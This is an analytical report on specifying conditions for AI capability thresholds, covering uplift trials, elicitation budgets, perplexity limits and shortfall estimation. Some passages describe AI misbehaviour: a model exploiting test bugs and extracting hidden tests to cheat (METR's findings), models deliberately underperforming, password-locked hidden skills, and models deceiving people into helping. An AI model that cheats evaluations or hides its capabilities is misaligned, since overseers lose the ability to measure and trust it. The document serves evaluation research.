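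| Outcome | Creating known threats | Obtaining, producing or deploying weapons | Completing three laboratory tasks |
| Size of difference | "Meaningful" | "Significantly" | Planned to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% |

Anthropic's version comes closer to a target descriptor because it also assumes the attacker has funding. Its one-year limit applies to the attacker's whole project, not to a model's run on a test task. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, nearly 13 times as long as participants had in the trial.

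The size of the difference is the hardest element to settle. Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement to interpret words such as "significant" and "meaningful". A ratio alone doesn't show how many more people succeed. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only two successes per hundred people, while a rise from 40% to 60% adds twenty. The number of extra successes matters more for expected harm, so the descriptor should give the baseline rate and the difference in percentage points. If it also gives a ratio, it should specify whether the ratio applies to one task or the whole sequence. A 1.4-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would make success on all three about 2.7 times as likely, although Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for their core sequence was only 1.3.

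The outcome needs a rule for counting participants who drop out. Hong and colleagues counted them as failures in the main analysis, and the advantage in the cell-growing task, 68.8% against 55.3%, narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The main analysis suits a claim about everyone who tries, while the second is more relevant to people who persist.

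### The cost of trials and what replaces them

A trial precise enough to settle a threshold claim could be very large. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² [P₀(1 − P₀) + P₁(1 − P₁)] / (P₁ − P₀)²

where z₁ depends on how much risk of a false alarm the researchers accept, and z₂ on how sure they want to be of detecting a real effect. To detect a doubling from the 6.6% that Hong and colleagues observed, with an 80% chance of success and a one-sided 5% test, they would have needed about 250 people per arm, or more than three times as many as they had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard of 0.5% for new claims, which would raise the number to about 540 with a two-sided test.

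Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished testing in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models were available. Another of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees explained that researchers can't simply rerun a trial on the next model, because they have to recruit new people.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study, argues that uplift studies should give up on statistical power and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. The step-by-step results from Hong's trial show that such descriptions are useful. But the report assumes regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer, and a company deciding whether a model has reached High needs one.

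Companies therefore rely mostly on substitutes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparing models on automated benchmarks takes days, while testing for a particular skill that is a barrier to attackers takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. One common rule is that the barrier remains if a novice using the model performs well below an expert on key tasks.

Good answers from a model don't guarantee good results from its user. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for strong scores on biology benchmarks, some of which leading models pass at expert level, but found no clear gain in completed work. Relying on the benchmarks would have overestimated how much the models helped novices, which is safer than underestimating it. But better interfaces and more practised users could increase uplift while benchmark scores stayed the same, so the overestimate may not last.

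The Frontier Model Forum suggests running uplift studies periodically to assess overall risk, not for every release. That seems to be the best use of them. A company could run the same benchmarks on the models used in a trial and on each new model, then order another trial when scores rose by a set amount or people's use of AI had changed substantially. One trial gives only a single point for calibrating benchmark scores against uplift, so the first few trials would have to be fairly close together.

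### "Without human intervention"

One way to meet each of OpenAI's Critical thresholds for biology and cybersecurity is for a model to complete the task "without human intervention". Testing this needs no comparison group, but someone still has to install the tools, create the accounts and write the goal. The descriptor has to distinguish this preparation from help with the task.

A workable rule is that a person intervenes when their action depends on what the model has done. Installing a debugger before the run is not intervention, and neither is an automatic restart after a software crash if the tester sets the restart rule in advance and applies it to every run. But an engineer who restarts the model because its log shows it pursuing a hopeless idea has intervened, even if she types no advice, because she made that judgement for the model. Picking the best of ten results by hand is also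 intervention. An automatic check may be acceptable if the system would have the same check in real use.

The set-up of a test can also contain hints. For example, if a folder holds only the faulty program, the model doesn't have to search for it. The tester should provide no more information than the stated goal and ordinary access to the target would give, and should publish the set-up so that others can judge it. A score achieved with hints can show how close a model is to working alone, but it can't establish that the model has reached a level that requires working without help. However, if a run fails because the tester entered the wrong password for the test network, the tester should correct the password and start again.

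Physical work needs a separate rule. If a model plans an experiment and a technician moves the samples exactly as instructed, a strict reading of OpenAI's condition for biology, "without human intervention", is violated, though the technician may contribute only manual labor. She might also notice a mistake and correct it without telling anyone. That condition suits a claim that the system can do the work with nobody else involved. For a capability it calls long-range autonomy, OpenAI instead uses "without being directed by a human", which suits a claim about who makes the decisions, and includes attacks in which the model deceives people into helping.

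## Four ways to write conditions into a target descriptor

A target descriptor describes performance at the boundary of a level, so its author has to decide which test conditions count. The author can name one set-up, allow any set-up within stated limits, base the limits on the resources a particular person or group would have, or set no resource limit and report how much the model needed. This choice can change whether a model near the boundary is judged to reach the level.

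In the formulas below, S(M, c) is the score of model M under conditions c, which cover the model variant, tools, scaffold, budget, attempts and human help. The cut score is τ.

### Fixed conditions

With fixed conditions, a model reaches the level if

S(M, c₀) ≥ τ

where c₀ is a single reference condition that the descriptor specifies in full. School tests use this form, and their administration manual supplies c₀.

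Fixed conditions make a claim easy to test, because a laboratory needs only one set of runs and another laboratory can repeat them. Apart from measurement error, a score below τ shows that the model doesn't meet the descriptor, since the claim covers only that set-up. Fixed conditions therefore suit comparisons between companies, or between this year's models and last year's.

A descriptor tied to a reference condition works poorly for misuse thresholds, because attackers choose their own conditions. A model still counts as below the level even if a better scaffold or another $20 per task would take it past the cut score. The reference condition also becomes outdated, as the original ARC-AGI-3 harness did.

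### Bounded conditions

A bounded descriptor gives a condition set C and counts the best result within it:

max {S(M, c) : c ∈ C} ≥ τ

For example, C might include every publicly available scaffold, any budget up to $1,000 per task and up to five attempts. The model meets the descriptor if at least one set-up in C reaches the cut score. This is closer to what an attacker needs, and evaluators can still find that the model falls short because C has limits.

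Adding set-ups to C can raise the maximum but never lower it. Widening C can therefore make a level easier to reach, so a company that wants to stay below the level has a reason to keep C narrow.

Testers usually can't find the true maximum. Six scaffolds, five prompts, four reasoning settings and three model variants make 360 combinations, and a tester who tries 12 of them finds only the best result among those 12. The difference between that result and the true maximum is the elicitation shortfall.

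Chance has the opposite effect. If ten set-ups are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of five points, the highest score will be nearly eight points too high on average. Rerunning the winning set-up on fresh tasks corrects this, but no similar step removes the shortfall.

The bounded form also gives no reason for C to stop at $1,000 and not at $10,000.

### Actor-based conditions

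An actor-based descriptor gets its limits from a threat model, which describes who might use the system and what they have. If C_A is every set-up that actor A could assemble with a given amount of money, skill, access and time, the model reaches the level if

max {S(M, c) : c ∈ C_A} ≥ τ

Goemans and colleagues argue for this approach because a model's absolute ceiling is becoming harder to find. As computation and scaffolds contribute more to performance, the search requires more computation and more experiments with scaffolds. They prefer to ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" and report that developers increasingly do so. The specified resources and timespan limit the answer, and the question is closer to the decision a company has to make, which depends on who could cause harm.

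A second argument comes from their reply to the objection that the base model still limits performance. They say that more people can do dangerous things as easily accessible capabilities improve, even if the ceiling stays the same. Suppose a well-funded laboratory scores 90% with each of two successive models, while someone with $1,000 scores 20% with the older model and 70% with the newer one. A descriptor based on the ceiling would record no change, but an actor-based one would record the increase.

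Money is the easiest resource to state, though a total alone doesn't fix the budget for a test. If D is the cost of preparation, n the number of tasks the actor wants done and r the running cost of each, the actor can afford any set-up for which

D + n × r ≤ m

where m is the actor's total money. An invented criminal group with $20,000 might spend $12,000 on building a scaffold. The remaining $8,000 would pay for one attack at $8,000 or 80 attacks at $100 each. The descriptor therefore has to state how many targets the group has in mind.

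Skill is harder to specify because building a good scaffold may take an expert months, but a beginner can download it in minutes. The descriptor should therefore separate what the actor could build from what the actor could use. Testers may also underestimate how skilled their opponents are. Goemans and colleagues cite a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in the autumn of 2025.

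C_A grows as prices fall and people publish better scaffolds, so a model can reach an actor-based level without changing. Every result therefore needs a date. Goemans and colleagues suggest retesting released models when new techniques appear, and watching public leaderboards for signs of these techniques. They consider forecasting most promising for gains from inference compute, where researchers have begun to find regular scaling patterns, and least tractable for gains from restricted assets.

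They also concede that a developer may still not anticipate everything others could elicit. An actor-based descriptor limits the search, but testers still have to guess what a clever person would do with $20,000.

### The OECD's development allowance

The OECD used an actor-based allowance when it asked computer scientists whether AI could pass its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people aged 16 to 65 on practical tasks such as reading a job advertisement or managing a budget. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* describes the 2021 study, which followed a 2016 pilot. Without running any AI system, eleven experts rated how confident they were that AI could answer each of 113 literacy and numeracy questions.

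Nobody had built a system for this test, so the experts had to imagine adapting existing techniques to it. The OECD asked them to assume that a research team had up to one year and $1 million to build and refine a system using current techniques. A technique counted as current if the research literature already covered it sufficiently. The experts had to imagine two systems, one for all the literacy questions and one for all the numeracy questions.

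The experts still disagreed sharply about numeracy, with four pessimistic and four optimistic, mainly because they had different kinds of system in mind. Those who assumed general techniques that would work on a wide range of similar questions gave lower ratings than those who assumed techniques built for a single question. None of the 11 experts changed their ratings after a four-hour discussion.

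The OECD then rewrote the instructions, added example questions and recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning. They agreed on how broad the system had to be, but their ratings differed because of the one-year allowance. Some expected the field to advance enough during that year for the system to succeed, while others rated the techniques that existed at the start. All four believed AI could not yet pass the numeracy test but soon would.

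The disagreements the OECD describes were about breadth and timing, not whether $1 million was the right sum. An AI capability descriptor with a similar allowance should therefore require one system to do all the tasks and give a cut-off date for the techniques. It should also state whether the team may adopt methods published while it is working.

The survey provides a model for stating reliability. A person whose score is in the middle of a level's range has about a 67% chance of completing tasks at that level. "Level 2" therefore implies a specific success rate, unlike the word "can".

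### Indexed conditions

An indexed descriptor leaves the budget open and reports the smallest one at which the model reaches the cut score:

b*(M) = min {b : S(M, c_b) ≥ τ}

Here c_b is a set of conditions in which only the budget b varies. Each level then has a maximum budget. For example, a model might reach the highest level if it needs no more than $100 per task, and the next level down if it needs no more than $1,000.

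An index is useful when people disagree about which actor to worry about. Someone worried about an attacker with $200 and someone worried about an attacker with $50,000 can use the same published result. An index also shows progress that a single cut-off would miss. If one model needs $900 per task and its successor needs $90, both pass a $1,000 cut-off, but only the index shows the tenfold drop in cost.

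The index covers only the budget, so the descriptor still has to fix or bound the tools, human help and other conditions. Testing costs more because the laboratory has to try several budgets. If the model never reaches the cut score, the laboratory can report only that b* is higher than the largest budget it tried. Because b* is measured in money, it also falls when token prices fall.

### A research-engineering threshold rewritten

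Suppose a company's framework contains the threshold "The system can do the work of a mid-career AI research engineer." This works as a policy descriptor, but a tester can't tell from it which tests to run.

An invented target descriptor for the same level could begin: "Under the conditions below, one system completes at least 60% of tasks that take a mid-career research engineer one to two working days, such as repairing a failed training run or reproducing an unpublished experiment."

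| Field | Wording in the target descriptor |
|---|---|
| Model variant | The most capable version that the company's research staff can use, without refusal behaviour that would interfere with the tasks and without training on the test tasks |
| Tools | A terminal, a code editor, internal code search and a computing cluster; no access to the solutions |
| Scaffold | The best general-purpose scaffold available to staff on 1 October 2026, chosen on separate practice tasks |
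| Budget | A stated sum for inference on each run, at prices on 1 October 2026; no more than 48 hours; up to 20 hours on one AI chip for experiments, paid for separately |
| Attempts | One final submission per run; the system may test its own work first but doesn't see the scoring tests |
| Human help | A one-page brief written before the run; nobody answers questions or restarts the system because of its progress |
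| Scoring | Hidden tests check the work, and then an engineer who doesn't know who produced it looks for shortcuts |
| Reliability | A task counts as complete if at least four of five separate runs succeed |

The budget field separates inference from experiments because research engineers also use computing power in their work. If training a small model cost $80 and came out of a $100 budget, the system would have only $20 left for reasoning. The engineers whose times define the tasks should have the same 20 hours of chip time.

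With the reliability field, the score measures how many tasks the system can complete dependably. Without it, a system that succeeded on 60% of runs for every task would get the same score as one that always succeeded on 60% of the tasks and never on the rest. Five runs are only a rough check. A task with a true success rate of 80% has about a 74% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 60% has about a 34% chance.

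The target descriptor still lacks an inference budget, and the four forms differ in how they specify it. Suppose the cut score is 60% and the system scores 35% at $10 a task, 52% at $100 and 64% at $1,000.

| Form | Budget rule | Score that counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $100 a task | 52% | Has not reached the level |
| Bounded | Any budget up to $1,000 a task | 64% | Has reached the level |
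| Actor-based, small start-up | $50,000 in total, with $10,000 for preparation and 400 tasks to complete | 52%, at $100 a task | Has not reached the level |
| Actor-based, the company's own researchers | Up to $1,000 a task | 64% | Has reached the level |
| Indexed | Smallest tested budget that reaches 60% | 64%, at $1,000 | Reaches a level set at $1,000, but not one set at $100 |

This threshold concerns how much the system could speed up the company's research, so the company's own researchers are the right actor for it. If an engineer's time cost $100 an hour, two days of it would cost $1,600, so the company would have good reason to pay $1,000 for the same work. The system should therefore count as having reached the level. The start-up's result would matter for a different threshold, one about what the system lets outsiders do.

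The indexed result needs more care. If the score rises evenly with the logarithm of the budget between $100 and $1,000, the system reaches 60% at

100 × 10^((60 − 52)/(64 − 52)) ≈ $464

But the curve is shallow here, gaining only 12 points for a tenfold increase in spending, so a small error in the score produces a large error in b*. If the true scores were four points higher, b* would be about $215, and if they were four points lower, it would be $1,000. Reporting b* as "between about $200 and $1,000" would reflect this uncertainty better than reporting it as "$464".

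### Objections to detailed conditions

One objection is that detailed conditions give a false impression of precision. Nobody knows whether a research system becomes dangerous when it can do 60% of certain tasks for $1,000 each. A 64% score on a 100-task test would also have a standard error of nearly five points, so the system's true score could easily be below the 60% cut score.

The danger raised in the objection is real, but it isn't a reason to leave the conditions out. A tester has to choose a budget anyway, and a descriptor without one only hides the choice. A descriptor needs enough detail to settle the differences that would change the verdict. In the invented example, the author needs to decide between $100 and $1,000 but can ignore the difference between $900 and $1,000 unless the score is very close to 60%. The OECD's experts already had an exact sum and needed a clearer account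 of breadth and timing.

Another objection is that companies will tune their models to any test they can read about. The OECD (2023) calls overfitting a common danger, because a system can excel on a test and then fail on tasks that differ only slightly from it. The same report describes doubts about Codex, an earlier OpenAI model that had scored well on university mathematics. Critics argued that a Python algebra package had solved the problems and that the system might have relied on answers recorded in the test material.

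The fixed form is the most exposed to tuning because a company can prepare for the exact set-up. Publishing the conditions but keeping the tasks secret and replacing them regularly can reduce this risk. The tools field would have settled part of the dispute over Codex by specifying whether an algebra package counted as part of the system.

Safety thresholds, however, create another incentive: a company that would have to add safeguards at a higher level may benefit from a low score. It could choose a reference condition in which its models do badly, or put little effort into finding a good scaffold. Overfitting would at least err on the side of caution, by placing a model too high. Someone other than the developer should therefore approve the condition set, and a bounded or actor-based descriptor should specify how hard testers must search within that set.

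The objection about policy meaning is more serious. An executive can see why it matters that a system does an engineer's work, but "60% of tasks at $1,000 each, with four successes in five runs" does little to help her decide what to do.

The best reply is to keep the policy descriptor general and put the conditions in the target descriptor, as testing programmes for people do. The OECD's work shows both the value and the risk of this division. The summary of the OECD's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, the report on the 2016 pilot, says that only 13% of workers use literacy, numeracy and computer problem-solving skills every day with a proficiency clearly higher than that of computers. It is easy to see why this matters, but readers might think it refers only to software already on sale. The pilot's experts were also judging what current techniques could do after some development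 work.

The policy descriptor should therefore include any condition that would change how an ordinary reader understands the claim. For the invented threshold, it could read, "The system can do much of the work of a mid-career AI research engineer at a cost the company would pay." The token prices and the scoring rule can stay in the target descriptor.

Under this division, a company could lower the budget in the target descriptor from $1,000 to $100 and leave the policy sentence unchanged, so that the system in the example no longer reached the level. The body that approves changes to the policy descriptor should therefore also approve changes to the target descriptor, and the company should publish both versions with its reasons.

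### Training compute

Some proposed thresholds avoid most of these fields because they don't depend on how well a model performs tasks. A training-compute threshold, for example, applies when

T(M) ≥ κ

where T is the computation that the developer used to train the model and κ is the limit. The formula doesn't contain c, so two laboratories can't disagree about the scaffold or the number of attempts. The developer can also estimate T before training begins, whereas a capability test has to wait for a model.

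Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Better algorithms can produce a high-risk system with less compute than previously thought necessary. A compute threshold can therefore miss a small, dangerous model and flag many large, harmless ones for evaluation. The Forum considers compute at best an initial filter for deciding which models need closer examination.

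Training compute also doesn't vary with how people use a model. The system in the worked example has the same value of T whether it scores 35% on a $10 budget or 64% on a $1,000 one.

### Perplexity limits

The limits that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed on 22 November 2026, based partly on perplexity, would also avoid most of these fields. OpenAI restated the proposal in a post on 30 November, which News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) attributes to chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman.

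The post's two principles are that developers should set limits, which change over time, on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and should show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI describes perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations.

A perplexity limit would take the form

L(M) ≥ λ

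for every model that developers may build, where L is log-perplexity and λ is the lowest value allowed. The sign is reversed because a lower L means better prediction. If the logarithms are natural, e^(−L) gives the typical probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next (strictly, the geometric mean). The log-perplexities below are from OpenAI, and the probabilities follow from them.

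| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that produced the mathematical results | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

These differences are small for such large changes in what the models can do. Pachocki also expects progress on the measure to look slower as models approach the floor, which is set by the part of the text that nobody could predict. Nobody knows where the floor is, so the same step in log-perplexity may mean more at the bottom of the scale than at the top.

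OpenAI hasn't given a value for λ. Pachocki wants developers to stop at a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to current monitoring of models' written reasoning. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

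Companies have made some progress on comparing their scores. thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, as reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base. The result is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same text, with permission, and the same tokenizer. For companies with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggests bits per byte:

BPB = (L × N) / (B × ln 2)

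where N is the number of tokens in the text and B its size in bytes. Suppose one tokenizer divides a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and another divides it into 200. A model with an L of 0.80 on the first and a model with an L of 1.00 on the second both score about 0.29 bits per byte. Their log-perplexities differ by a quarter, but they predict the passage equally well.

Bits per byte doesn't correct for differences in training data. A model trained on a lot of code would do better on OpenAI's internal codebase than an equally capable model trained mostly on prose. Pachocki acknowledges a similar problem with GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose predictions of code are a poor guide to their general abilities because of the data OpenAI trained them on.

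Perplexity describes only the base model, so it leaves out nearly every field in the worked descriptor. It also doesn't identify the capability, since two models with the same perplexity could differ in how much they help with a cyberattack. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity values. thezvi adds that perplexity and mathematical ability may have improved together partly because everything about the models was improving over time.

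Someone has to think of a capability before writing a target descriptor for it, and Pachocki says he doesn't know which capabilities will come next and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Perplexity has an advantage over descriptors here because it is a general measure, so it could prompt a closer look at a model whose new abilities nobody had anticipated. The Frontier Model Forum gives training compute this role, but perplexity would probably work better because it also reflects improvements in algorithms.

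Elicitation would still matter after a model reached the limit. OpenAI believes that the criteria for going past the first threshold should focus on whether developers can monitor their models. A monitoring test has conditions too, including the monitor's computing budget, the length of the task and whether the model is trying to hide its actions. For example, a monitor that catches 95% of forbidden actions in ten-minute tasks might catch a much smaller share in week-long tasks.

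## Testing and retesting a claim that a system has reached a level

Once a descriptor specifies a set of permitted conditions, a tester can show that a model has reached the level by finding one permitted set-up that works. To show that the model falls short, the tester has to argue that every permitted set-up would fail, including those nobody has tried.

### Proving a positive and a negative

A success counts only if the tester kept to the permitted conditions and the score came from the skill in question. Jo and Wilson describe cognitive diagnostic models, which separate skill from luck in educational tests. In these models, a test-taker with the necessary skills has some chance of slipping, and one without them has some chance of guessing correctly or finding a shortcut. Suppose a system without the skill has a 5% chance of finding a shortcut on each of 40 tasks. It has an 87% chance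 of solving at least one, so a single solved task is weak evidence of the skill until someone checks how the system did it. Its chance of solving 24 of them that way is negligible. When a single feat, such as escaping a hardened browser's sandbox, is enough to meet a threshold, an expert can check the exploit directly.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has found the model's best performance. Testing the parts of a dangerous task separately doesn't solve this, because a model that narrowly fails at each part might still learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

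Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle. For misuse, testers don't need to find a model's limit, only to elicit more capability from it than the people who might misuse it could. Testers may have an advantage, such as permission to fine-tune or access to a model without refusal training, but they lose it if an attacker steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet this standard, and they point out that information about what states can do is classified. Their objection is strongest against a claim that a model lacks a capability under any conditions, and a bounded descriptor contains no such claim.

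OpenAI deals with the asymmetry by sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI can't rule that out. A test can have three outcomes: the tester shows that the model has reached the level, rules it out, or does neither. Under this practice, the third outcome leads to the same safeguards as the first.

A company that labels a model "High" because testers could not rule out a capability may delay a harmless model or restrict legitimate users. The label also becomes ambiguous, because it can mean either that testers saw the capability or that they could not rule it out. The company should state which of these it means.

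### Estimating the elicitation shortfall

Ruling out a level requires an estimate of how much capability the test failed to elicit. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether a model could solve more tasks with better engineering, or how much each further unit of effort would add.

An effort curve supplies some of the missing information. To make one, the tester records the best score so far against the work spent on prompts, tools and scaffolds. In this invented example, each doubling of effort adds about five-eighths as much to the score as the previous doubling.

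| Engineer-days spent on elicitation | Best score so far | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | – |
| 2 | 38% | 8 points |
| 4 | 43% | 5 points |
| 8 | 46% | 3 points |
| 16 | 48% | 2 points |

If the pattern continued, all further doublings together would add about three points. But the curve describes only the returns on methods the team already knows, and someone else may have a better one.

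A case from 2024 shows how large the error can be. Barnett and Thiergart report that in the first published results from CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflow flaws, which let an attacker write data beyond the memory set aside for it. Another project, Naptime, then built a new scaffold for the same model and raised the success rate to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. If the condition set had allowed Naptime's tools and one attempt, the original test would have had a shortfall of at least 66 percentage points. The model is old and the example is extreme, but a flat effort curve from the first team would not have revealed the shortfall.

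Having independent teams elicit the same model is a partial remedy. Their overlap can also give a rough estimate of what both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose team A gets the model to solve 40 of 100 tasks and team B gets it to solve 36, with 30 tasks in common. If the teams' successes were independent and the tasks equally hard, the estimated number of solvable tasks would be

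40 × 36 / 30 = 48

The teams solved 46 different tasks between them, so the estimate suggests that they missed about two. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to solve the easy tasks, which inflates the overlap, and teams that read the same research will overlook the same methods. The estimate measures the shortfall only if one permitted system could combine both teams' methods.

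Testers can also check their methods on a model whose hidden ability they know in advance. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the hidden skills without the password.

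Evaluators can express the result of such a check as a recovery rate. If a locked model scored 70% with the password and 20% without it, and the elicitation team reached 65% without knowing the password, the team would have recovered (65 − 20)/(70 − 20), or 90%, of the hidden performance. The rate is useful for comparing elicitation methods, but a team can't assume it would also recover 90% of a new model's hidden performance, because a skill that researchers have deliberately locked may be easier to recover than one that nobody has yet found a way to use.

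The three methods give an estimated shortfall δ that can go into a rule for excluding a level. With a one-sided 95% margin for sampling error, the tester rules the level out only if

S + δ + 1.645 × SE < τ

where S is the best score obtained, SE its standard error and τ the cut score. For the model in the effort-curve example, a test of 100 tasks gives a standard error of about 5 points. The upper estimate is 48 + 3 + 8, or 59%, just below a cut score of 60%. If the shortfall could plausibly be six points, the upper estimate becomes 62% and the tester can't rule the level out. Quadrupling the number of tasks would halve the sampling margin to about four points, bringing it back to 58%, but it would provide no evidence about whether six points is the right allowance.

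### Running elicitation as an experiment

The reliability of shortfall estimates depends on the experiments behind them. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute wrote because methods differed between its teams and transferred poorly between models and tasks. Under the checklist, researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They keep test material out of their development data. They also find and fix gross failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help.

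AISI asks its researchers to report negative results as well as positive ones. This saves colleagues from repeating failed ideas and also makes an effort curve possible. If a team records only the changes that helped, nobody can tell how many attempts failed before its last improvement.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in 2026. The guidance suggests dividing a benchmark into an exploratory set of two to five items, a tuning set of about 70 to 80% and an evaluation set of about 20 to 30%. Evaluators may study the tuning set as much as they like but should not look at the evaluation set until they have finished adjusting the prompts and settings.

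Holding back tasks in this way makes the score on a small test less precise. If 25 of 100 tasks remain for evaluation, the standard error at a score of 50% is 10 points, twice what it is with all 100. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets matters more. For a threshold claim near the cut score, it would make sense to use fewer tasks for tuning or to write more tasks.

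The guidance covers only automated tests. It leaves out agent tests, expert assessments and uplift studies, which supply much of the evidence for the highest thresholds, but its rules on separate data and full records would apply to them too.

### Human users and deployment inputs

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get from a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous a model might become because something it encounters in use triggers behaviour that the test didn't produce.

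Human-bounding elicitation depends on the testers being at least as capable as the people they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and have more skill. When outsiders publish a better scaffold, the contractors can use it too, so they keep their advantage. But no team could stand in for the entire community of machine-learning researchers, which is the relevant comparison when a company permanently releases a model's weights.

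Comparing labour and skill doesn't help much with deployment inputs. Suppose a research agent fails a test that gives it a short brief and an empty folder. Inside a company, it may read years of internal code and notes, which could contain the step it was missing, even if nobody prompts it cleverly. To rule this out, testers have to imitate the material, length of use and opportunities the model will have in deployment, or argue that these couldn't make up for what it lacks.

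Fine-tuning on human demonstrations may also set the bound too low. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents call the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent trained to copy people might give up a strategy that suits it better. Models may deliberately underperform in tests, so a low score is reassuring only with separate evidence that the model was not doing so.

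A threshold claim should state the purpose of the elicitation. "Novices could not extract this capability with $1,000" and "this capability will not appear while the agent does its normal work" may concern the same model and skill, but a company could have good evidence for only one.

### How cheating changed a time horizon

We have assumed so far that the tester knows which runs succeeded. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

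METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

If a descriptor required a system to succeed half the time on tasks that take a professional a 40-hour week, the central estimates from the same runs would put Sol below the level under the standard rule and above it under either alternative. The choice of rule also changes how Sol ranks against other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule's estimate of 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

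Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which the run doesn't establish. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about the horizon. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because little evidence was left. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

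How to treat a run in which the model breaks into the scoring system depends partly on the descriptor. The break-in is evidence of hacking skill, so a cybersecurity evaluator might want to record it as a finding, but it is not evidence that the model can build the software the task asked for.

METR still concluded that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This argument is reasonable for a model some distance below a threshold, but it would be much weaker for a model near the threshold, because a trend can't show that a particular model hasn't departed from it.

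METR also believes that a task's wording and the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found unclear rules in its own tests. Its instructions for CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities, forbade models to look up additional details of the vulnerability. But CAISI thought it legitimate to download the target software's source code, as human researchers would, so a model that interpreted the rule strictly was at a disadvantage. The new rule lets models use the source code but not published exploits or detailed analyses, and a second rule requires them to exploit the vulnerability named in the task.

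CAISI advises evaluators to state only the rules they intend to enforce, to state all of them, and then to check that models followed them. Removing some loopholes is easier than checking whether models used them. CAISI now runs coding tests without internet access, while its cyber tests allow models to install software packages and visit approved sites.

Repairing the test and running it again is better than any of METR's three ways of counting, when this is feasible. For what they call spurious failures, METR's older guidelines (METR, 2024) let evaluators count the run as a success, patch the individual problem, or fix the cause and rerun the task. If a failure reflects a real limitation, evaluators should try to improve the model's performance on practice tasks but leave any failures in the final test as they are. A descriptor that required repairing and rerunning the test after cheating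 would replace the disputed run with a fair one, although a capable model might then find a different loophole.

### What a tester has to report

A reader needs to know all these choices to check a threshold claim, but published research often omits them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to compare the models in these papers with the best one publicly available at the time of each evaluation.

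The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the frontier, and that gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5.

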